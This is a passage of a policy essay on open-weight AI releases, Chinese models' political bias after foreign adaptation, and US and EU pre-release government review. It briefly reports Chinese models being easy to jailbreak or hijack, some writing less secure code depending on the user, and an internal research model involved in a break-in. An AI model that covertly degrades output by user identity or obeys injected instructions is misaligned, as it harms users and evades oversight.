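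Model size matters even more for the argument, because most downloads are of small models. In Lambert and Brand's data, models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three quarters of downloads. Small models have an even larger share in Hugging Face's own count, which covers more kinds of model. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), a Chinese summary of Hugging Face's summer report, says that models below one billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads to date and those above 100 billion for only 1%.

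The debate over release norms is mostly about frontier models. A Western developer could withhold any model with the hacking ability of K3.1 Pro and still compete for nearly all of those downloads. The adoption figures therefore support publishing better small models but give little reason to publish the most dangerous large ones.

The real shortage of Western releases is in large models. Most American open models above 100 billion parameters released in the first seven months of 2026 were versions of Chinese models. This overstates the shortage, because many were compressed or converted copies, including a large number that the chipmaker AMD uploaded. Still, few American companies had published an original model of that size.

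### Tests of political bias abroad

Chinese chatbots refuse many political questions at home, but the third premise also requires that the censorship persist after someone abroad downloads and adapts the model.

Ito and Takaguchi (2025), in *Exporting Ideologies via AI?*, tested this with models that Japanese companies had built on Qwen. They took 300 questions from a test set that a Chinese standards institute and Fudan University had written to check compliance with China's rules. The questions covered overthrowing the government, harming the country's interests or image, and splitting the nation. They asked 17 Chinese models, four Japanese adaptations and four versions of Llama these questions in Chinese, then searched the answers for phrases such as "I cannot answer" or "As an AI language model".

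The Chinese models refused or hedged on 40.7% of the questions, the Japanese adaptations on 11.7% and the Llama models on 5.8%. The four Japanese adaptations varied widely. Two never refused or hedged, one did so on 11% of the questions and one on 35.7%, close to the Chinese average. One adaptation called Taiwan "an inseparable part of China", and another called the Uyghur independence movement "illegal, violent and destructive".

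The refusal rates are harder to interpret than those two answers. Many of the questions ask for help with something dishonest, such as using false information to win support for Uyghur independence or distorting history to attack the Communist Party, and an American company might also want its model to decline them. Llama 2 13B refused or hedged on 21.3% of the questions, a higher rate than three of the four Japanese adaptations, though Meta presumably wasn't trying to protect the Party. On the other hand, a search for stock phrases misses fluent but slanted answers. The questions were also in Chinese, so the test doesn't show how the models would answer a customer writing in Japanese.

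Like DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen3 can slant an answer without refusing to answer. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* reports that the China Media Project, a US research group, used trick prompts to get Qwen3 to list the points it would follow when describing China's international reputation. One was to avoid "any negative or critical statements".

So adaptation can remove at least the refusals, but not reliably. All four Japanese models had been trained further on Japanese text, and Ito and Takaguchi could not tell why this worked for two of them and not the others. A developer who sets out to remove the bias may do better. Within weeks of R1's release, the American company Perplexity published a version that it said was free of political censorship and pro-Beijing bias. This kind of repair is possible only with open weights, which complicates the view that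 openness itself is the channel of influence.

A company can repair the bias only if it knows about it. Ito and Takaguchi found that some adaptations of Chinese models were registered in Japanese government projects as "domestic base models". A ministry that buys one may not think to check its answers about Taiwan for bias.

The effects may extend beyond politics. Yaqiu Wang, a fellow at the University of Chicago, told ChinaFile that censored training data would also make a model less reliable on other subjects, though ChinaFile cites no test of this. The evidence on security is firmer. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (October 2026) reports that independent testers found Chinese models far easier to jailbreak or hijack than American ones, and that several of the Chinese models wrote less secure code depending on who the user was. To a company that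 lets a model run its software, these weaknesses could matter much more than evasive answers about the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown.

### Influence and dependence

The last step of the argument conflates two ways a Chinese model could give China power abroad. China could influence what users read in the model's answers, or users could come to depend on the company that supplies the model and, through it, on the Chinese government.

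A Chinese model's political bias can influence users only if they ask it about politics. Carl Franzen, an editor at the technology site VentureBeat, told ChinaFile that businesses mostly use models for questions like "Where is my order?" A customer asking a shop's assistant about a return would not notice a bias toward the Communist Party.

Suppose, as an invented example, that of every 100 AI products in some country, 70 are built on Chinese models, a quarter of those answer questions about politics or history, and half of these keep the bias, which makes about nine biased products. If a good Western release persuades the developers of 20 of the 70 to switch, about six biased products are left. The release has helped, but 17 or 18 of the 20 switches made no difference to what anyone read about China. The effect would be larger if the products that switched were schoolbooks or search engines,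 so a government worried about influence should probably look at those first.

Some of the people affected live under autocracies outside China. A woman in Kazakhstan with relatives in Xinjiang might ask a local chatbot about the camps there. If the developer built it on a Chinese model without correcting the model's political bias, she may get the Chinese government's account. Her case supports this argument much better than that of the average OpenRouter customer.

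At an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President J.D. Vance warned governments that partnering with authoritarian regimes on AI would mean "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". This warning about dependence is fair for a hosted service. According to its privacy policy, DeepSeek stores users' data in China, and Canada, Australia, the Czech Republic and Taiwan have restricted the use of its service on government devices.

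People who download a model's weights can run it without the developer's continued involvement. A hospital in Nairobi that runs Qwen on its own computers sends nothing to Alibaba, and Alibaba can't switch the model off. By contrast, Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5 overnight when Washington suspended it.

Some dependence remains, because models become outdated. If Alibaba stopped publishing, the hospital would keep a model that fell further behind each month, and engineers who had built their systems around Qwen would find it tedious to switch. Webster suggests that using Qwen may also lead customers to Alibaba's paid cloud services. These are real commercial and diplomatic gains for China, but they are much less serious than control over another country's infrastructure.

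The fourth step, the conclusion, doesn't follow as stated. Supporters of restraint mostly wanted to keep hacking tools from criminals and better instruments of repression from autocrats. Releasing a new American open model would not stop a Chinese police bureau from using Qwen. It might reduce the spread of Chinese censorship, but that is a different harm from the ones restraint was meant to prevent. The earlier steps do support a weaker conclusion, that restraint has a drawback its supporters should take into account.

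Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, instead used the substitute argument when he told Hall he doubted the value of restricting American developers. That argument doesn't depend on Chinese models being biased, but it barely applies to abilities that Chinese developers haven't yet published.

### Proposed remedies

American policy has favoured open models since July 2025, when the Trump administration's AI Action Plan said that the country needed "leading open models founded on American values". The plan left developers to decide whether to release their models openly and promised only a supportive environment. OpenAI released gpt-oss a few weeks later, but it must have been preparing the model well before the plan appeared, so the plan can't have had much to do with the release. About 16 months later, the best open model was still Chinese.

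The Manhattan Institute wants a firmer commitment to open releases. Its brief points out that American open releases are one-offs, so nobody can plan around the next one, and that the leading laboratories keep even their old models closed, partly for fear of distillation. The same laboratories are asking Congress for a safe harbour from antitrust law so they can work together against security threats, including distillation and theft. The institute proposes that any laboratory claiming the safe harbour must publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, each after it has passed an independent risk evaluation.

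This is the most interesting of the proposals, because it rewards developers for publishing but keeps the test for danger. These aims conflict, since developers need a schedule they can rely on, but an evaluation is useful only if it can stop a release. If an evaluator found in the week before a deadline that a model was too good at hacking, the laboratory would stand to lose a legal privilege. Letting it publish a smaller or older model instead would ease the pressure. Laboratories could also decline the bargain, and those with the most to lose from distillation might do so.

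American developers could also compete by making their open models safer. Anyone can remove a model's refusals, so they offer little protection against a determined criminal. But most companies want to keep safeguards that protect them. They want a model that won't hand over customer records when a web page contains instructions to do so, and if Chinese models really are easier to hijack, better resistance would be a selling point for American ones.

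A government could instead restrict Chinese models. In *Where the Weight Lies*, a Lawfare article, Meyers, Tridgell and Sharma (2026) ask what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. A ban on government use is easy, and several countries have one for DeepSeek's app. A government could also order cloud companies within its reach to stop hosting particular models. It would be much harder to stop people from keeping a file that is already on thousands of computers.

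Adaptations make a ban harder still. By August 2026 Hugging Face held 151,448 models derived from Qwen, according to Constellation Research, and by the end of November more than 170,000, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026). Officials would have to decide whether a Japanese model built on Qwen, or Perplexity's version of R1, counts as Chinese. Counting such models as Chinese would also ban many of the largest American open models, while exempting them would let anyone get round the ban with a little fine-tuning.

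A ban would also most hurt people with the fewest alternatives. Hugging Face's staff needed a Chinese model to investigate a break-in at the company, and countries without a frontier developer are constantly in a similar position. Even in South Korea, which has several serious AI companies, only about 15% of new models were built on a domestic one. If Washington discouraged both American open releases and the use of Chinese ones, developers there would be left with hosted services that Washington can suspend.

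### The argument inside China

All of these remedies assume that Chinese companies will keep releasing open models. Doing so is a fairly recent choice, though the Western debate often treats it as fixed. Hugging Face's *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”* records that Baidu and Moonshot moved from mostly closed models to open ones only in 2025.

On 17 July 2026, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Xi Jinping called on countries to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Webster thinks that listeners who took this as a decision in favour of open weights misread it. The phrase about open source goes back to a 2017 government plan, which predates the debate over language models. Xi also offered four views on AI, and the one straight after openness was the need to "ensure security and controllability". In Webster's reading, the government wants both and has not yet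 settled how to balance them.

The Chinese government could stop a release, so Webster infers that officials looked at DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 and found the risk acceptable. They had reasons to accept it, since open models bring Chinese companies attention, talent and investment. American chip controls make it hard for those companies to serve many users themselves, so they lose less than OpenAI would by letting others run their models. Cheap open models also undercut American firms' prices.

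A threat to China itself might change their minds. A hacking model works as well against a bank in Shanghai as against one in New York. Shen (2026) reported in the South China Morning Post that several analysts thought restrictions might be coming. One of them, Mark Witzke of the University of California San Diego, said that as open models approached the risks of Mythos, China might "make the same calculation as the US". Webster also thought this entirely possible, but noted in August that British and American testers still rated Chinese models well behind the frontier.

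That reassurance weakened when K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests. The Chinese government evidently allowed the release. Officials may be more tolerant than Witzke expected, or they may not have seen results like AISI's beforehand. The next such release will be better evidence of how tolerant they are.

Companies may also close their models for their own reasons. James Wang, a technology investor, told ChinaFile that Chinese firms might do so if they felt they had a significant lead, just as American firms might open up more.

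The case for Western restraint depends heavily on how likely Chinese developers are to hold back too. Suppose that withholding a dangerous model prevents harm worth 10 units if they also hold back, but prevents nothing and loses influence worth 2 units if they don't. If p is the chance that they hold back, restraint is worthwhile when 10p is greater than 2(1 − p), or when p is above one in six. The numbers are invented, and they would differ between a hacking model and a model that writes good Uyghur. But someone who assumes that Chinese developers will release whatever the West does has set p at zero, and then no amount of prevented harm could justify restraint.

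The chance also depends partly on what Western governments and companies do. An American developer that publishes a dangerous model on the grounds that the Chinese will do it anyway gives officials in Beijing the same excuse. An agreement between the two governments might raise p for the few abilities that frighten both, such as attacks on banks and power grids. The agreement would be much less likely to cover censorship or surveillance, since the Chinese government doesn't regard its own use of either as a danger.

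## Government review before release

Governments can agree to hold back models capable of hacking only if they learn what a model can do before its developer launches it. Britain's test results for Kimi K3.1 Pro came too late. Pre-release review, meaning any process in which a government hears about or examines a model before launch, could give officials that knowledge in time. It also gives them some influence over which models people can use.

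### Notification, testing, approval and licensing

Critics tend to call any review "licensing", but governments can ask for much less than that.

| Form of review | What the developer has to do | May it launch if officials object? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | Tell the government about the model | Yes | The EU's rule on reporting models trained with very large amounts of computing power |
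| Testing | Let officials try the model | Yes | The US Commerce Department's agreements of May 2026 |
| Approval | Wait for consent to a particular launch | No | China's security assessments of public chatbots |
| Licensing | Hold a permit that officials can attach conditions to and withdraw | No | The export licence that Washington demanded for Fable 5 |

Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed the May agreements, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Testing can turn into approval without any change in the law. A developer may launch a model despite the testers' concerns, but it will need the same officials' goodwill for its next one.

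### The order of 2 June 2026

President Trump cancelled a signing ceremony on 21 May for a draft order that, according to The Next Web, required a 90-day review before release. He thought the order could weaken America's lead in AI. On 2 June he signed a milder order, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

The order applies to "covered frontier models", meaning those whose hacking ability passes a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), a military intelligence agency, decides which models qualify, based on classified tests. Trump gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer could ask whether its model qualifies, let the government use the model for up to 30 days, and help choose "trusted partners" for early access.

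The order's 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, though press reports often describe them as a wait before public release. The order sets no limit on how long the partners then have the model to themselves. A developer that used all 30 days and then ran a two-week preview would reach the public after about six weeks. Rivals keep training during the government stage, while defenders outside the government have no access to the model, so a long stage uses up part of the defenders' head start. The order also directs the cybersecurity agency CISA to make AI security tools, including covered models where appropriate, easier to get for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, which are like the scattered defenders in Commey's model.

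Trump also stated that nothing in the order's section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence for developing or releasing them. But a later section leaves every agency's existing legal powers intact, and ten days after the signing the Commerce Department used one of them to demand an export licence for Fable 5. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer can't sue to enforce the no-licence clause.

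### The August framework

The White House finished the framework by its deadline at the start of August, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), but did not publish it. On 4 August officials went through it with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, as Forlini reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). The officials did not let anyone scan or photograph it, which left companies relying on memory, according to Axios. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the document was still unpublished.

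Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from unnamed people who attended or heard about the meetings. They told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either. Models under review would stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who used them. Officials from several agencies would review the models and wanted versions as close to the finished product as possible.

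The framework leaves out open models, although review before release matters most for them because nobody can recall published weights. One explanation is that Chinese developers would not take part. The lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". But that does not justify exempting American open models, and the exemption lets an American developer avoid review by publishing its weights. *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials told companies they were considering including open models.

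### How voluntary GPT-5.6's preview was

Even before the framework existed, a White House request to OpenAI tested how voluntary government review would be. In June two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science, asked the company to offer GPT-5.6 first to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" abilities.

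The preview began on 26 June with around 20 organisations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. OpenAI sent the government the organisations' names and got feedback on them, according to Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026). Neither side published criteria for choosing the organisations. CAISI tested the model while OpenAI's experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

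In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said it was limiting access at the government's request, but that this should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from defenders as well as ordinary users. OpenAI accepted the limit as the best route to a wide launch. In its own tests, the model fell below the company's highest danger level for hacking. The model found flaws in Chrome and Firefox and produced parts of an attack, but did not build a complete one by itself. OpenAI also cited uncertainty about such tests as a reason for a phased release, so it may have wanted some kind of preview even without the government's request.

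When Axios reported in July that the administration had given OpenAI a green light, a White House official objected. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said, adding that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies".

That is legally correct. But OpenAI began its preview two weeks after the government had forced Anthropic's best models off the market. OpenAI had been working with officials since before then, so fear of similar treatment can't fully explain its decision, though it probably made refusing less attractive. The preview delayed OpenAI's launch by 13 days, and Fable 5 was offline for 19. If OpenAI had known both figures and cared only about lost days, refusing would have been the better choice if the chance of a similar order was below 13/19, or 68%. On 26 June, however, Fable 5 had no return date, and withdrawing a product that customers rely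 on does more damage than launching it late, so a much smaller chance could have been enough to make OpenAI agree.

In Fortune, Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, called the arrangement since Mythos an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules. That description can't be proved for GPT-5.6, because nobody knows what officials would have done if OpenAI had refused. Still, the preview was closer to approval than to testing, because the government had a say in who the first customers were.

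### The September accord

On 29 September Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI). The companies promised "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Trump called the one-page accord "morally binding", and Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start".

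The companies and Trump's AI task force agreed on the first deadlines on 3 December. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reported that each company must set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors will therefore start a month before there is an agreed minimum to audit against. Companies face no penalty for missing a deadline.

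Under these dates, no launch has to wait for an audit, so the accord controls releases less than the June order does. But it could catch problems that the order misses. The OpenAI model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in was an internal research model, and a 30-day review shortly before launch would have come too late to prevent an attack during testing. An auditor might notice such a problem earlier if the company gave the auditor access to its internal systems.

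### The European Union's powers

Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). The maximum fine is 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €40 billion could owe up to €1.2 billion. For companies with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million, which could ruin a start-up.

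Developers must notify the European Commission when a model passes a threshold of training computation, but they don't need its consent to launch. The Commission will therefore mostly use its stronger powers on models that are already available. Intervening after release spares developers a wait for approval, but it works for hosted models and not for open weights.

Neither system is designed to protect people living under autocracies. The American threshold is based on a model's hacking ability, and the AI Act addresses risks on the European market. A model that was unusually good at sorting through conversations in Uyghur could pass both without anyone considering whether an authoritarian government might want it for surveillance.

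### Control over releases as control over information

Review before release also raises a problem closer to home, because an elected government that can hold back or shape models gains some of the control over information that critics fear in autocracies. The argument has four premises:

1. Review lets officials delay a model, limit who gets it or press for changes to it.
2. People increasingly get their information from such models.
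3. Officials, or their successors, may use this influence for political ends.
4. Outsiders can't detect or stop them if the criteria are secret and the requests informal.

GPT-5.6 and Fable 5 bear out the first premise, and ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users make the second hard to dispute.

The known American reviews were about hacking, and no public case shows a reviewer asking a company to change a model's answers about politics. The Trump administration does take an interest in those answers, though. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met a test of ideological neutrality. The order set a condition for selling to the government, so it affects other customers only if a developer decides it is simpler to offer everyone the same version.

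The fourth premise describes the American system of 2026 fairly well. If a later NSA director added the ability to write "election disinformation" to the classified tests, developers might notice, but the public would have no old and new documents to compare. Forlini quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

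American review still differs from China's political vetting of chatbots. The American government delayed one model by 13 days over concerns about hacking, and reporters covered the dispute almost daily. The worry is that a less restrained government could misuse the same procedures. Abolishing review would still leave power concentrated, because a handful of companies would then decide alone what everyone else may use, and voters can't remove their executives.

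### Limits on the reviewers

One reply is to publish the criteria. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump in September to release the framework. Its 28 signatories ranged from the progressive Center for American Progress to the free-market Americans for Prosperity. They accepted that some parts might have to stay secret, but warned that the review process carried "the power to deny or restrict access for the general public". They also thought that sharing the framework only with the largest companies would disadvantage smaller and open-source developers. Semafor reported related industry fears that companies would not volunteer for review if they had not seen the rules.

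The government has reason to keep its test questions secret, since publishing them would help developers train for the test and might help attackers. But it could still state which abilities it tests for, who decides, how long the decision may take and what counts as a reason to object, just as an examination board can publish a syllabus without publishing next year's questions.

Courts are another possible check, but they need a decision to review. If officials say that they neither require nor grant permission, OpenAI has no refusal to appeal, and neither does a company that officials kept off the list of first customers. The order against Fable 5 was much harsher but easier to contest, because it was a formal legal demand. One of Anthropic's customers sued. A judge would rarely rule within 13 days, but a ruling on one model could restrain officials when they review the next.

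Independent testers could show whether officials' fears about a model were justified, but the government's own testers may not be free to do so. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the June order. The accord's auditors will work for the companies that hire them. University researchers are better placed to check for political interference, and they could do it at little cost. They could ask each new model the same few hundred political questions, as Pan and Xu did with Chinese models, and look for sudden changes after a review. They couldn't prove who had caused a change, but journalists could ask about it.

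Congress could also replace informal requests with a statute. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill, would create a civilian-led framework for overseeing frontier models instead of leaving key decisions to the NSA, according to Fortune. A statute can define the grounds for delay, set a deadline and provide for appeals, but it can also make a bad system permanent. China's rules for generative AI are published and legally binding, yet they serve censorship because their criteria cover political opinions and no independent court will strike them down. Narrow criteria and a right of appeal therefore matter more than publication or legislation alone.

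### Authoritarian practices in democracies

Some research suggests that the line between the two kinds of state is less clean than the argument so far has assumed. In *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), Sania, Ziosi and Barez traced how governments and companies planned, built and ran six AI systems:

- Flock Safety's licence-plate readers in the United States;
- live face recognition vans in Britain;
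- SlimmeCheck, which assessed welfare applications in the Netherlands;
- Lavender, which the Israeli military used to select targets;
- the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a police system in China;
- Sfera, a face recognition system in Russia.

They treated authoritarianism as a set of practices as well as a type of government. They found the same features enabling it in democracies and autocracies, though in different combinations, and had expected those features to differ a great deal between regimes. The features included police access to data that other agencies had collected for administration, gaps in the law, staff who ignored required human checks, and software that encoded membership of protected groups.

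All six cases are surveillance, policing or military systems, so the study offers no direct evidence about generative models or release decisions. Sania and colleagues also chose cases with enough public documentation in English, and compared the systems' features but not how much harm they did. Finding the same gap in oversight in Britain and China doesn't mean people in the two countries face the same danger.

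Two of their ideas apply to the American review system. They use "symbolic safeguards" for accountability procedures that lack real enforcement, and the accord's audits will fit that description if companies can ignore them without penalty. They also found that responsibility can disappear in fragmented systems as well as centralised ones, because each participant can say that another is responsible. Under the August framework, officials from several agencies review a model, the company formally makes the decision, and the White House denies having given permission. A small security firm that wanted to know why it couldn't use GPT-5.6 in June would have struggled to find anyone obliged to explain.

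A developer deciding whom to serve can still use the type of government to judge what will happen after abuse, but it is a weaker guide to whether a particular police force will abuse the system. A driver whom American police have wrongly tracked can sue them and talk to a newspaper, while a Uyghur in Xinjiang can do neither safely.
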